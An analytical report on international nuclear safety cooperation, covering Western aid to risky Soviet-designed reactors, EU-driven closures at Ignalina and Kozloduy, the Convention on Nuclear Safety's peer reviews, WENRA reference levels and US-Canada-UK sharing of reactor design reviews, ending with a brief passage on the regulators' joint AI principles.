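In 1994 the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, said that closing the least safe reactors early would be a very important measure of American success in strengthening Russia's regulator. That regulator, Gosatomnadzor, had no nuclear law to support its authority and could order a closure only if it showed that an accident was imminent or very likely. The NRC commented on a draft law, mainly to make the regulator's independence clearer, and President Yeltsin signed the law in November 1995. Both agencies saw the law as a significant step.

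The new law did not lead to closures. In 1998 the EBRD found that Gosatomnadzor did not consider itself bound by the conditions Russia had accepted for running its riskiest reactors. But at least one senior official there agreed with the West, and told GAO that RBMKs were inherently unsafe and should be shut down. By Selin's measure, the NRC's work in Russia had failed by 2000, although it may have made Russian inspectors better at their jobs.

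The NRC also managed its share badly. After more than seven years, it had no long-term plan with goals, dates and ways to measure success. One office ran the work in Russia and Ukraine, and another ran it everywhere else. The NRC did not commit $506,000 meant for Ukraine within two years, so it had to return the money to the US Treasury. Its officials gave conflicting reasons, including poor coordination between offices and doubts about whether staff had justified the spending.

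These failings were partly excusable, because the NRC had expected the programme to be short and American licence holders objected to paying for work abroad. The agency's estimates of the staff needed fell from about 35 full-time posts in 1994 to about seven in 1999. GAO later recorded that the NRC had carried out all of GAO's recommendations, including those for a strategic plan and more unified management.

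GAO criticised the Energy Department for straying from its purpose by allotting about $7.5 million to a laboratory in Slavutych, the town where Chernobyl's workers lived, to create jobs before the plant closed. The laboratory employed about 25 people, compared with about 6,000 at the plant. The department replied that the laboratory had played a critical role in Ukraine's commitment to close Chernobyl. GAO thought the closure would depend on larger economic and political matters, and that fire doors should take priority over the laboratory.

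### Did the aid keep dangerous reactors running?

Improving a dangerous reactor can also give its owner a reason to keep it running. Suppose a reactor would close in five years without foreign help. If the help halves the yearly risk of a severe accident but leads the owner to run the reactor for 15 years, the total risk rises by half. If the owner would have run it for 15 years anyway, the same help halves the total risk. The value of the aid therefore depends largely on how long the reactor would have run without it.

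American officials saw the problem early. Selin told Congress in October 1993 that it was hard to separate short-term safety repairs from upgrades that might encourage an operator to consider running a plant longer. GAO gave a similar warning in 1994. Two years later, it questioned an Energy Department project, worth about $8.5 million, to bring Western maintenance methods and tools to RBMK plants. The department objected that its equipment did not extend any reactor's life. GAO replied that better maintenance keeps parts in service longer, which helps a plant keep running even if its official life is not extended.

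By 2000, safety experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the IAEA were telling GAO that the aid had encouraged operators to keep the riskiest reactors running. The clearest evidence was a letter that Russia's economy minister sent to a representative of the German chancellor in May 1999. He thanked the donors for helping Russia modernise its plants, including the most dangerous ones, and made clear that Russia did not intend to close any of its RBMKs or oldest VVERs.

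However, Russia had rejected closure before most of the aid arrived. In 1994, when donors had completed only 7 per cent of their projects, Russian officials were already calling the closure of RBMKs "pure fantasy". They disagreed with the West about how dangerous the reactors were, and they wanted more nuclear power. The aid was also small compared with the cost of closure. A 1993 study by the World Bank and two other institutions estimated that replacing the riskiest reactors would cost about $21 billion, roughly 11 times what all donors had given by 1999. The aid was too small to persuade a country to close its reactors, so it was probably also too small to be the main reason for keeping them open.

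Chernobyl provides some evidence for the opposite view. Ukraine shut one of the plant's reactors in 1996 because it could not afford to replace worn-out parts, so foreign help with maintenance could in principle have kept the reactor open.

The donors replied that the reactors were already endangering people and that it was right to reduce the risk until the reactors closed. A US State Department official said that all the donors had judged this worth the chance of prolonging operation, although they recognised only later that their aid might do so. They also tried to withhold equipment that would lengthen a reactor's life. In June 1999, for example, the US Energy Department refused to replace a main steam valve at one of Russia's oldest VVERs. The donors' reasoning seems sound for Russia, which was unlikely to close its reactors soon whatever they did. It is weaker where a government was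 short of money and undecided about closure. In those cases, the donors would have done better to agree closing dates before paying for repairs.

### Closure as a condition of EU membership

The EBRD had offered grants in exchange for closing dates, with little success. In return for $28 million, Bulgaria agreed in 1993 to shut its four oldest VVERs by 1998 if it had enough replacement power. Lithuania accepted $38 million in 1994 and agreed to stop one of its two RBMKs at Ignalina by mid-1998 unless its regulator granted a new licence. Bulgaria did not find the replacement power, and Lithuania's regulator, which was receiving Western help, granted the licence. All six reactors were still running in 2000.

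The EU had more to offer, namely membership, and it required candidates to close any reactor that they could not bring up to international standards at a reasonable cost. Western Europe's nuclear regulators had formed an association partly to assess the candidates' plants. Nuclear Engineering International reported during the membership talks that Lithuania had to agree to close Ignalina 1 before the talks could begin, and Ignalina 2 to join with the first group of new members in 2004. All three countries then closed their reactors.

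| Reactors | Country and year of joining | Type | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2 | Bulgaria, 2007 | Oldest VVER | 2002 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4 | Bulgaria, 2007 | Oldest VVER | 2006 |
| Ignalina 1 | Lithuania, 2004 | RBMK | 31 December 2004 |
| Ignalina 2 | Lithuania, 2004 | RBMK | 31 December 2009 |
| Bohunice V1, unit 1 | Slovakia, 2004 | Oldest VVER | 31 December 2006 |
| Bohunice V1, unit 2 | Slovakia, 2004 | Oldest VVER | 31 December 2008 |

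Lithuania and Slovakia had promised to close four reactors between them, and they closed all four after joining the EU, when it could no longer refuse them entry. By then their promises were legally binding. Lithuania's, for example, were in a protocol to its accession treaty, according to EU Monitor.

The plants closed early, while they were still producing cheap power. The Ignalina reactors had been due to run until 2014 and 2017, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Europe yes nuclear no*, and Lithuania negotiated about €500 million in compensation. EU support for all three countries came to €2.85 billion between 1999 and 2013, according to a European Parliament summary. That is about €356 million for each of the eight reactors, far more than any country had received per reactor in the 1990s.

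Many Lithuanians still thought it was a bad bargain. The Jamestown Foundation's *Phase-Out Dilemmas at Lithuania’s Nuclear Power Plant* describes how Ignalina had supplied 80 per cent of the country's electricity output and made it a major exporter. The plant's reactors had also run for years without an incident. Electricity prices rose sharply after the second reactor closed, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Lithuania*. The Lithuanian government later rejected a European Commission offer of further money, arguing in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Consultations with the EC on financial assistance* that it fell short of what the treaty had promised.

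Bulgaria and Lithuania are the best evidence that leverage mattered, because the same reactors stayed open under the EBRD agreements and closed under the EU ones. But the EU agreements differed in more than the offer of membership. They provided much more money, left less room for exceptions and came several years later, when the candidates' economies had improved and their reactors were older. Unlike Russia, the countries that applied to join had also chosen to adopt Western rules in general.

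Ukraine closed Chernobyl although it was not a candidate for EU membership, which shows that membership was not the only incentive that could work. In 1995 it agreed with the G7 to close the plant by 2000, in a deal that was expected to include about $2.3 billion in loans and grants. Ukrainian officials complained that the money was not coming, and in April 2000 GAO doubted that the plant would close on time, but Ukraine shut the last reactor that December. Armenia, which was not a candidate either, kept its old VVER running well past the 2004 closing date it had accepted.

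At most, the comparison shows that closing a reactor a country depended on took a large reward and a firm date, and that advice and small grants did not achieve it. It provides little evidence about how to make a running reactor safer, since operators could not learn to handle a leak from membership talks. Even the EU's influence weakened once the reactors were shut down. The European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) found that the funding had not given the three countries the right incentives to dismantle the reactors promptly and at a reasonable cost.

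### The last RBMKs

Since Ignalina 2 closed, Russia has been the only country running RBMKs. It closed four of its 11 large ones between 2018 and 2024, two at the Leningrad plant and two at Kursk, and is building newer VVERs as replacements. The first of these at Kursk has supplied power commercially since May 2026. Two new units planned for Smolensk passed an environmental review in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Smolensk's planned new units get environmental approval* (2026).

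Russia is not hurrying to close the rest. Telyashev (2026), in *Директор Курской АЭС назвал срок продления работы 4-го энергоблока*, reports that in August 2026 the director of the Kursk plant said it was preparing the case for running its fourth RBMK for another five years, which could make the reactor the longest-serving of its type. Closing old reactors also means paying to dismantle them. Makichyan (2026), in *Russia’s nuclear plants are ageing. Who will pay to dismantle them?*, warns that by about 2037 Rosatom's bill for this and for cleaning up sites could exceed its net profit.

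Telyashev describes such extensions as normal for plants that have been through deep modernisation. In 1999 Russia's economy minister credited Western aid with supporting that modernisation, but nobody seems to have worked out how much of it the aid paid for.

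## Do safety treaties and peer reviews change what regulators do?

While Western governments were paying for fire doors and simulators at Soviet-designed plants, they were also negotiating a treaty to cover civilian power reactors everywhere, including their own. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in October 1996 and now has 98 parties (97 states and Euratom). The negotiators wanted countries with dangerous reactors to join, so they wrote general principles instead of technical standards and left out penalties. GAO, which audited the Convention in 2010, reported that the aim was to get as many countries as possible to sign.

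Each party must have a nuclear safety law and an independent regulator, keep its plants acceptably safe throughout their lives, and prepare and test emergency plans. Every three years it must also explain to the other parties how it does this.

### Reports, questions and a meeting in Vienna

A review cycle starts when governments send in their national reports, about seven months before they meet. They read one another's reports and exchange written questions and answers. They then meet in Vienna for two weeks. For the first week they split into groups that mix countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each country presents its report to its group and takes questions. The group then agrees on a short review, which can list challenges for the country to address in its next report. The country under review belongs to the group, and the group decides by consensus, so a government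 can in principle block criticism of itself.

Before the April 2026 meeting, parties asked 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). The groups that evaluated countries identified 164 challenges. But 33 parties asked no questions, and 13 sent no report. None of those 13 has a power reactor, which makes their missing reports less important. Uneven reviewing may be a bigger problem, because the parties noticed that the groups had used different methods, despite checklists meant to make them consistent.

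Questions from other governments can have modest effects, even in countries with long-established regulators. After governments queried its report for the 2008 meeting, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and NRC licence holders, though it did not promise to adopt them.

A country that does badly in a review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety faces no formal consequence. GAO pointed out before the first review meeting that the Convention relied on peer pressure. In 2010 Russia was still running 11 RBMK reactors, and its regulators told GAO that upgrades had made the reactors safe enough. EU officials said the Convention was never meant to close such reactors, so the EU had made closing them a condition of membership.

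The parties can do even less when a regulator loses control of a plant. Ukraine told the 2026 meeting that it could meet its obligations only in part because it had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in armed conflict. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says that Russia's presence there prevents Ukraine from regulating the plant effectively. Other parties disputed how the meeting should report the matter, and their statements went into a separate record.

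### Inviting foreign regulators to inspect the regulator

The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) looks at one country in much more depth. A government asks for a mission and agrees its scope with the IAEA. Its regulators then assess themselves against IAEA standards and send the results to a team of regulators from other countries. The team visits, interviews managers and staff, and writes recommendations and suggestions. A few years later, if the government asks again, a team returns to check progress.

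Britain hosted a full mission in October 2019 and received 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. In May 2021 it asked for a follow-up, and in January 2024 seven regulators from seven countries, including Canada, France and the United States, visited for a week. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) records that the team closed 19 of the recommendations and 10 of the suggestions. For example, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, now requires a safety assessment before it consents to work with high-risk radiation sources.

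The team also made four new recommendations and two new suggestions. It found that HSE and a Scottish healthcare regulator could not recruit and keep enough specialists, which had reduced their ability to do their jobs. Fixing a shortage like this takes government funding, so foreign reviewers can only point it out.

Other countries have closed many of their items too. Japan closed 22 of 26 between 2016 and 2020, according to its regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2020). Canada closed 12 of 20 between 2019 and 2024, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report*. The IAEA warns readers not to compare such numbers between countries. One item may need a new law and another only a revised guide. Reviewers can also close an item before the work is finished. In Spain, they closed some items because they were confident that the authorities would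 complete the work, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework* reports.

Japan's experience gives a better idea of when governments act on the advice. An IRRS team visited in June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later mission, said the 2007 team had raised a problem with inspections that Japan never acted on, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). The 2016 mission again called for stronger inspections. This time Japan responded, and by 2020 had an inspection programme with greater powers of access to nuclear sites, according to the IAEA.

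Between the two visits, Japan suffered a disaster and replaced its regulator. The reviewers had found a real weakness early, but the government fixed it only when it had its own reasons to. Better inspections might not have prevented the accident, which began with an earthquake and tsunami. Japan still invites reviewers and hosted another mission in early 2026.

### Writing common rules in Europe

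The Convention's principles are too general for anyone to say exactly which ones a country fails to meet. Members of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which had assessed reactors in countries applying to join the EU, wrote more precise requirements for existing reactors, called reference levels. The nearly 300 reference levels covered 18 subjects, such as staff training and fire protection, and most came from IAEA standards.

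WENRA (2011) explains how the members then compared themselves with the list. For each level, a regulator had to say whether its national rules contained an equivalent requirement and whether all its plants met the level in practice. It gave each answer one of three grades:

- A: the country already matched the level.
- B: the country differed, but could justify the difference on safety grounds.
- C: the country differed and needed to change.

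Panels of other members challenged the grades. Each regulator then published a plan for dealing with its Cs by 2010.

In 2006, national rules contained only about half of the levels, and Czech legislation was inconsistent with 172 of 288. Yet most plants already did what the levels required, because operators often followed a regulator's expectations without a formal rule. France, for example, had few formal regulations on plant design and operation, but it needed to improve practice on only about 15 of roughly 300 levels.

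So the first effect was mainly on written rules. Finland planned to copy the levels into its safety guides almost unchanged. Belgium, whose regulations had mainly dealt with protection from radiation, started work on new rules for reactor safety. Several countries missed the 2010 deadline, partly because governments or parliaments had to approve the new rules. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that regulators influence one another, because a common text can be traced into national rulebooks.

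After Fukushima, WENRA added or revised 101 reference levels, many on natural hazards and severe accidents, and its members agreed to adopt them by 2017. WENRA's *Peer Review of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) describes a new round in which members graded themselves and challenged each other's grades. Britain could not be graded this way because ONR had only told its inspectors to treat the levels as good practice. Two later WENRA counts, *Status of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018) and *Preliminary Status of the Implementation of the 2020 Safety Reference Levels* (2026), cover the full list.

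| Date | Levels counted | How many were in national rules | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Nearly 300 | About half | Self-assessment, challenged by peers |
| October 2015 | The 101 changed after Fukushima | Each level adopted by between 2 and 13 of 15 countries | Self-assessment, challenged by peers |
| January 2018 | 342 | About 89 per cent on average; one country lacked 123 | Self-assessment |
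| January 2026 | 362 | About 97 per cent on average; one country lacked 60 | Self-assessment, not yet challenged |

The gap has clearly narrowed, although the rows are not strictly comparable because WENRA kept revising the list. Peer pressure contributed, but so did EU directives of 2009 and 2014, which obliged member states to strengthen their nuclear safety rules. Belgium drafted a single regulation to satisfy both WENRA and the 2009 directive.

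WENRA has less evidence about practice. WENRA (2023) examined ten levels on severe accidents and found that plants in most countries met them. Hungary was still installing backup diesel generators, and Bulgaria and Czechia were still working on ways to cool a melted core. The members checked one another's answers for detail and consistency, but nobody visited the plants to verify the answers.

### How the Swiss amendment became a declaration

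Switzerland wanted to make some of the lessons of Fukushima binding worldwide. In December 2013 it proposed adding a paragraph to the Convention. It would have required countries to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land off site for a long time. The controversial sentence said that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants". Owners of old reactors might then have to upgrade them towards the standards of new ones.

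In spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. According to Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, the United States lobbied against it, and Russia and Canada also signalled opposition. *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, by the Swiss regulator ENSI, also lists China and India among the major nuclear countries that had not consented.

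Cost was one of the main objections. More than half of the world's reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, and many governments feared that upgrading them would be expensive. A US State Department official compared the proposal to putting a Ferrari engine in a Volkswagen. Some countries also said it was unclear what the duty to upgrade would mean technically, and a European diplomat said the opponents saw it as a matter of national sovereignty.

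Opponents also argued that the amendment would harm the Convention itself, because national parliaments would take years to ratify it and some might refuse, leaving countries under different rules. Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, reports that some diplomats feared a tougher treaty would discourage governments already reluctant to submit fully to peer review.

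The conference met on 9 February 2015 and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) gives both texts. The declaration keeps the Swiss objectives for new plants and adds that these plants should avoid early radioactive releases and any large enough to require long-term protective measures. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The declaration is not legally binding. Bloomberg reported that it fell short of the Swiss goal of making operators install backup systems to contain contamination.

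Switzerland chose not to force a vote. ENSI explains that even if Switzerland had won, the amendment would not have bound countries that did not ratify it, and that most of its supporters either had no nuclear plants or already had similar rules. The amendment would therefore have bound mainly the countries with least to change. Russia was satisfied because the Convention's integrity was preserved, which Berdennikov (2015) counted among the main results in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*.

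The complaint about delay was the weakest objection, since governments could have adopted the declaration at once and still pursued the amendment. The worries about cost and a split were more serious. Without the large nuclear countries, the amendment would have done little for most of the old reactors that Switzerland wanted to improve.

The declaration did change what governments must discuss, because they agreed to cover its principles in their national reports. At the 2026 meeting they said that those reports confirmed "continued alignment" with it, but this was their assessment of themselves. WENRA found that operators in its member countries had made many of the relevant improvements long before the declaration, so even real compliance would not show that the declaration caused it.

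### What members think and what anyone has measured

GAO's 2010 audit is the most substantial evaluation of the Convention. GAO sent a questionnaire to all 64 parties for which the Convention was then in force, and 32 completed it. Nearly all of those 32 said the Convention had been very or somewhat useful in strengthening safety, both at home and worldwide. The low response rate is less of a concern because the countries that replied ran 404 of the world's 437 power reactors and were otherwise similar to those that did not.

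However, many of the officials GAO interviewed had taken part in the process they were asked about. GAO promised not to attribute their answers, which may have made them franker, but they were still giving opinions about whether safety had improved. Some gave more specific examples. Chinese and Pakistani representatives said the Convention had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent and effective. Russian officials described a system for communication between Russian and Finnish plant operators that had grown out of contacts made at review meetings.

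Half of the respondents said the Convention was less useful because it had no performance measures. GAO recommended that the United States encourage other parties to include such measures in their reports, and noted that the plant operators' association already published figures on unplanned shutdowns and industrial accidents. Sixteen years later, the summary of the 2026 meeting gives the number of challenges and good practices but no measure of whether plants have become safer.

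Such a measure would still not show what caused any change. By 2010 every country with a nuclear power programme except Iran had joined the Convention, which left almost no non-members for comparison. IRRS missions allow more comparison because countries host them at different times. But governments already committed to reform are probably the most likely to invite reviewers, just as they are to ask for training. The best measurements available are WENRA's counts, which cover rules and provide little information about accidents.

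### Does honesty depend on secrecy?

The main objection to peer review is that governments choose what to show. They decide whether to invite a mission, and they write the first assessment of themselves. Supporters reply that regulators will admit to foreign colleagues problems that they would hide from the public.

Most of the officials GAO consulted agreed with the supporters. About two-thirds of survey respondents opposed letting the public watch review meetings, and some interviewees said confidentiality had led their countries to write fuller reports. Publicity would embarrass these officials, so their view deserves somewhat less weight. But most respondents also wanted the public to see more of the results, which suggests that they cared more about keeping the discussions private than about keeping the conclusions secret.

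WENRA's review of the post-Fukushima levels is a rare check on how much regulators overrate themselves. Many countries' scores fell after their peers challenged them, but generally not by much. The regulators were grading themselves against published rules and knew that colleagues would examine their answers. Regulators can avoid scrutiny more easily in the Convention's reviews, because its principles are vaguer and more than three-quarters of GAO's respondents said a lack of resources had kept them from sending people to every group's sessions.

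There is also evidence that regulators can be candid in public. WENRA shared its annual progress counts only with its members until it decided in 2016 to publish them. Even after that decision, one country reported in the 2018 count that it lacked 123 reference levels. Britain's published IRRS report describes regulators with too few specialists to do their work fully. Slovenia and Switzerland posted their answers to other governments' questions after each of the Convention's first four review meetings. These cases support publishing a review's conclusions more than opening its discussions to the public, because admitting to a missing rule is easier than admitting to a near miss at a named plant.

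Reporting under the Convention has become more public. Governments once had to opt in to having their national reports posted on the IAEA's public website, and only 30 did so for the 2005 meeting. The IAEA now posts every report 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects.

Publication does not affect a government that refuses to take part, but other governments can press it to do so. A Swedish official who helped draft the Convention told GAO that countries faced peer pressure to host missions. Even Iran accepted one in early 2010, when its first power reactor, at Bushehr, was nearly complete. The team recommended that Iran join the Convention, but it had still not done so by April 2026.

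## Can regulators share a reactor review and still decide for themselves?

Peer reviews cover how a country regulates in general. Since 2019, the American and Canadian nuclear regulators, later joined by Britain's, have worked together to assess whether particular reactor designs are safe.

A company selling one reactor design in the United States and Britain normally has to convince two regulators, even though the pumps and fuel work the same way in both countries. Each regulator grants licences under its own law and answers to its own public if a plant fails. Legal requirements also differ, since the US regulator, the NRC, checks a design largely against detailed rules, while British law mostly sets goals. Sites differ too, as the UAE's regulator found with its Korean reactors. A regulator may also inspect a plant for 60 years, so it needs staff who understand the plant, and they gain that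 understanding partly by reviewing it.

Britain examines new designs through a generic design assessment, a voluntary review separate from any application to build at a particular site. The Environment Agency (2025), which handles the environmental side, says the full process has taken up to five years. Repeating such reviews in each country is a particular problem for small modular reactors, because companies hope to make them cheaply by producing many identical units, and the units won't be identical if every regulator asks for its own changes.

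### Four degrees of sharing

| Degree | What a regulator does with a foreign regulator's work | What it still judges for itself | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Reads it or watches it being done | Everything | European regulators observing Britain's review of the Rolls-Royce small reactor |
| Joint review | Examines the same question together and writes a common report | Whether the findings satisfy its own law | US-Canadian reports on parts of new designs |
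| Reliance | Uses the findings in place of some of its own work | Which findings to accept, local matters and the final decision | The UAE's use of the Korean regulator's review |
| Automatic recognition | Treats a foreign approval as its own | Nothing about the design | None between the US, Canada and Britain |

Automatic recognition would make a reactor approval valid abroad, much as a driving licence from one EU country is valid in the others. When someone raised the idea at the IAEA's 2025 General Conference, officials from all three regulators replied that each country would still make its own decision. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) said that technical information could be shared across borders but "the regulatory decision stays national", according to World Nuclear News' *Canada-US-UK regulatory cooperation*.

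A regulator that keeps the final decision may still have little independence. If it has read only another agency's conclusions, it has the legal right to disagree with them but may not know enough about the design to do so.

### From single questions to a whole reactor

Jammal traced the cooperation to talks between pairs of regulators that began around 2008. The NRC and the CNSC signed a memorandum on advanced reactors in August 2019 and started with small questions. Before it had a full design, a company would send both regulators a white paper on one idea and ask what questions they would have. David Skeen of the NRC describes this approach in the American Nuclear Society's *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too*.

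The first white paper came from X-energy, an American developer that wanted to design its reactor vessel to one engineering code and manufacture it to another. The regulators jointly found this "viable" if X-energy made certain technical additions, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators complete first licensing cooperation*. They later reviewed another company's method for listing events that could start an accident in its molten salt reactor. In a report that the NRC lists among its joint work, they also agreed on how to show that TRISO fuel, which consists of coated particles that withstand very high temperatures, is fit for use, and identified gaps that may need filling for particular designs.

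The two regulators had a chance to work together more closely on the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, because utilities in Ontario and Tennessee both wanted to build it. In September 2022 they signed a charter to collaborate on the reactor, which the CNSC says aimed to cut duplication and lead eventually to joint safety reviews. In 2023 they examined the company's safety strategy and its plan for a containment structure made with steel plates. The CNSC found the proposals generally consistent with its own requirements but wanted more work in some areas, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

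The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had just begun its own assessment of the BWRX-300 when it joined in March 2024 through a three-way memorandum. The memorandum lets each regulator take the others' results into account but does not change national law. According to ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026), the NRC and the CNSC shared their joint review of the construction methods, and the CNSC also supplied a detailed review of the shutdown systems' reliability. The manufacturer presented its control system to all three regulators at once.

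The manufacturer and the two North American utilities also help steer this cooperation. They meet the regulators twice a year, including at chief-executive level, while Poland's regulator and a Polish developer observe. This helps the regulators work on the same questions at the same time, but it also gives companies a say in what their regulators work on.

### How much time did it save?

ONR finished its assessment in December 2025, just under two years after starting. ONR (2025) called it the quickest so far and credited not only its American and Canadian colleagues but also a shorter process, good documents, a responsive company and lessons from earlier reviews.

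At the IAEA conference three months earlier, officials had cited a 30 per cent time saving in Britain. The World Nuclear News account gives no baseline for this figure, and the review was unfinished at the time. A comparison with the full five-year process would be misleading, because GE Vernova Hitachi chose to stop after two of the three steps, before the detailed assessment. ONR says in its *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300* (2025) that the results are not comparable with those of the older, longer reviews.

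A fairer comparison is with the two other small reactors that have been through the same two steps. ONR had little foreign work to draw on for either.

| Design | Step 1: agreeing the scope | Step 2: fundamental assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce SMR | 12 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| Holtec SMR-300 | 10 months | 19 months | 29 months |
| BWRX-300 | About 11 months | 12 months | About 23 months |

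The second step took 25 per cent less time for the BWRX-300 than for the Rolls-Royce reactor and 37 per cent less than for Holtec's, so the officials' figure is plausible. But sharing probably does not explain all of the time saved, because ONR had assessed reactors from the same family as the BWRX-300 between 2013 and 2017 and chose not to repeat that work where the designs were similar. Three reactors are too few to separate the two effects. None of the three regulators appears to have published the staff hours saved, which would be a better measure of effort than months.

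### Where national differences remained

ONR used the other regulators' work but still raised three concerns of its own about the BWRX-300. These were leaks of cooling water that operators could not isolate, how to dismantle the plant, and whether its control systems were different enough from each other. The last matters because a backup that shares software with the main system could fail for the same reason. GE Vernova Hitachi produced plans to resolve all three, and ONR found no fundamental flaw that would rule out building the reactor in Britain.

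The three regulators had not settled what they each expect of backup control systems. They planned a workshop in February 2026, more than three years after the US-Canadian charter, to set out their national positions. They would then send the manufacturer a report on where they agreed and differed. ONR also complained that parts of the company's safety case cited NRC requirements without explaining why they should apply under another country's rules.

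So far these differences have led to extra questions and analysis, and the published findings on the BWRX-300 contain no case of one regulator accepting what another rejected. But extra questions can change a design. ONR warned GE Vernova Hitachi that changes might be costly if it waited until it had a British site to address British concerns. A company that wants one standard reactor therefore has a reason to satisfy the strictest regulator early, so a British objection could improve plants in Canada or Poland. ONR may influence those countries more this way than through any advice it could give them directly.

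The opposite problem arises when one country relaxes its rules. At the IAEA conference, Michelle Catz of GE Vernova Hitachi asked what would happen to cooperation if the United States dropped regulations that other countries kept. Mike King of the NRC replied that the agency intended to avoid disrupting work already under way and that it was restricted in what it could share at the time.

### The 2025 US-UK agreement

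On 15 September 2025 the NRC and ONR renewed an earlier memorandum and added new commitments. They would aim to finish design reviews within two years and site licensing within one. Each would lead parts of a review and recognise the other's assessments after checking them enough to satisfy national law. Where one had already assessed a design, the other would accept as much of that work as possible. The two regulators thus plan to rely on each other's work, which goes well beyond exchanging information.

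By early December 2026 neither regulator appears to have completed a review under these terms. Much of the activity has been preparation. ONR planned workshops at the NRC in March 2026 and new guidance for April, and it has named contacts for particular designs. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), ONR told ministers in September that it was adopting a more flexible approach to design assessment, as part of wider British reforms due to finish by the end of 2027.

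X-energy's Xe-100 will be an early test. In September 2026 the British government told regulators to begin assessing it, and the company expects them to use documents that the NRC has already reviewed. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) mentions an evaluation of about three years. If that refers to the design assessment, it is a year longer than the new target. On 3 December the government endorsed plans for up to 12 of these reactors at Hartlepool, in north-east England.

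Holtec's SMR-300 has become the pilot for closer cooperation. British authorities will use the company's planned plant at Palisades, Michigan, as the reference for their assessment, according to a Reuters report quoted by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear in nuclear-news' *US/UK collaborate for nuclear "race to the bottom"?* (2026). Britain will not simply accept American work. ONR completed the first two steps of its assessment in March 2026, before Holtec had sent the NRC its main safety analysis for Palisades. Holtec sent that analysis in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Second part of construction permit application submitted for SMRs at Palisades* (2026). ONR expected to be the first regulator to reach a formal judgement on the design, and arranged to brief NRC staff on its findings.

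Cooperation also depends on what companies decide to build. ONR's most successful work with the American and Canadian regulators was on the BWRX-300, but it has greatly reduced that work because Britain chose another design for its first small reactor project.

### Would one regulator's mistake spread?

Beyond Nuclear calls the US-UK agreement a race to the bottom. It argues that President Trump's orders have already shortened American reviews, and that Britain would accept the results for reactors that nobody has built before. The group opposes nuclear power, but its concern does not depend on that. If British staff accept an American analysis that contains an error, the error will affect both countries' reviews, and pressure on the NRC to decide quickly will affect Britain too. Foreign aviation regulators faced a similar problem after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which they had accepted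 largely on American advice.

But two separate reviews give less protection than they seem to. Both regulators start from the same company's data, and many regulators use the NRC's computer codes. Neither can check everything. ONR, for example, examines only a sample of each safety case.

Suppose two regulators each have enough staff to study ten of a reactor's 20 safety topics, flaws are spread evenly among the topics, and a close study catches 90 per cent of a topic's flaws. If both regulators study the same ten topics, they catch 99 per cent of the flaws in those topics and none in the rest, so they catch about half of all flaws. If they divide the topics, they catch 90 per cent of all flaws. Real regulators concentrate on the most dangerous topics, where a second look is worth more, so the gain from dividing the work would be smaller.

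Sharing reviews therefore makes reactors safer only if regulators use the time they save to check something nobody has checked. If they finish sooner instead, they lose the second check without any gain in safety. This is the most serious objection to the US-UK agreement, which is mainly meant to speed up reviews.

Diego Lisbona of ONR told the IAEA conference that "it's not blind acceptance", because staff check what they take from others. The three concerns about the BWRX-300 support his claim. But ONR did that work before the new targets applied, and the published summary of the agreement calls for "appropriate due diligence" without specifying how much. King said technical staff were at first cautious about each other's opinions but later came to see them as useful rather than something to question. That trust makes sharing efficient, but it also makes errors harder to catch. As a safeguard,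 each regulator could repeat a few of the analyses it accepts, chosen without notice.

Weak regulators might gain most from sharing reviews, but they are the least likely to be full partners. Jammal said the partners needed similar experience, and that Canada would support others but did not want them to slow it down. ONR offers newcomers more limited help, such as hosting two Polish inspectors for a month in October 2025 and contributing to an IAEA toolkit on using other regulators' reviews.

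### Common expectations for AI in nuclear plants

The same regulators are trying to agree on AI while few rules about it exist. They are concerned only with AI used as a tool inside nuclear facilities. Other public bodies test the safety of AI models in general.

In September 2024 the American, Canadian and British regulators published a joint paper of principles. It covers the security of AI systems, the quality of their data and the use of agreed standards, but sets out no specific regulatory steps, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. Matt Dennis, who leads the NRC's work on AI strategy, said that few agreed standards existed yet and that the engineering principles already used for nuclear plants were a good place to start. A month after the joint paper, the NRC published a study that found its own regulations and more than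 500 guides generally adequate for AI.

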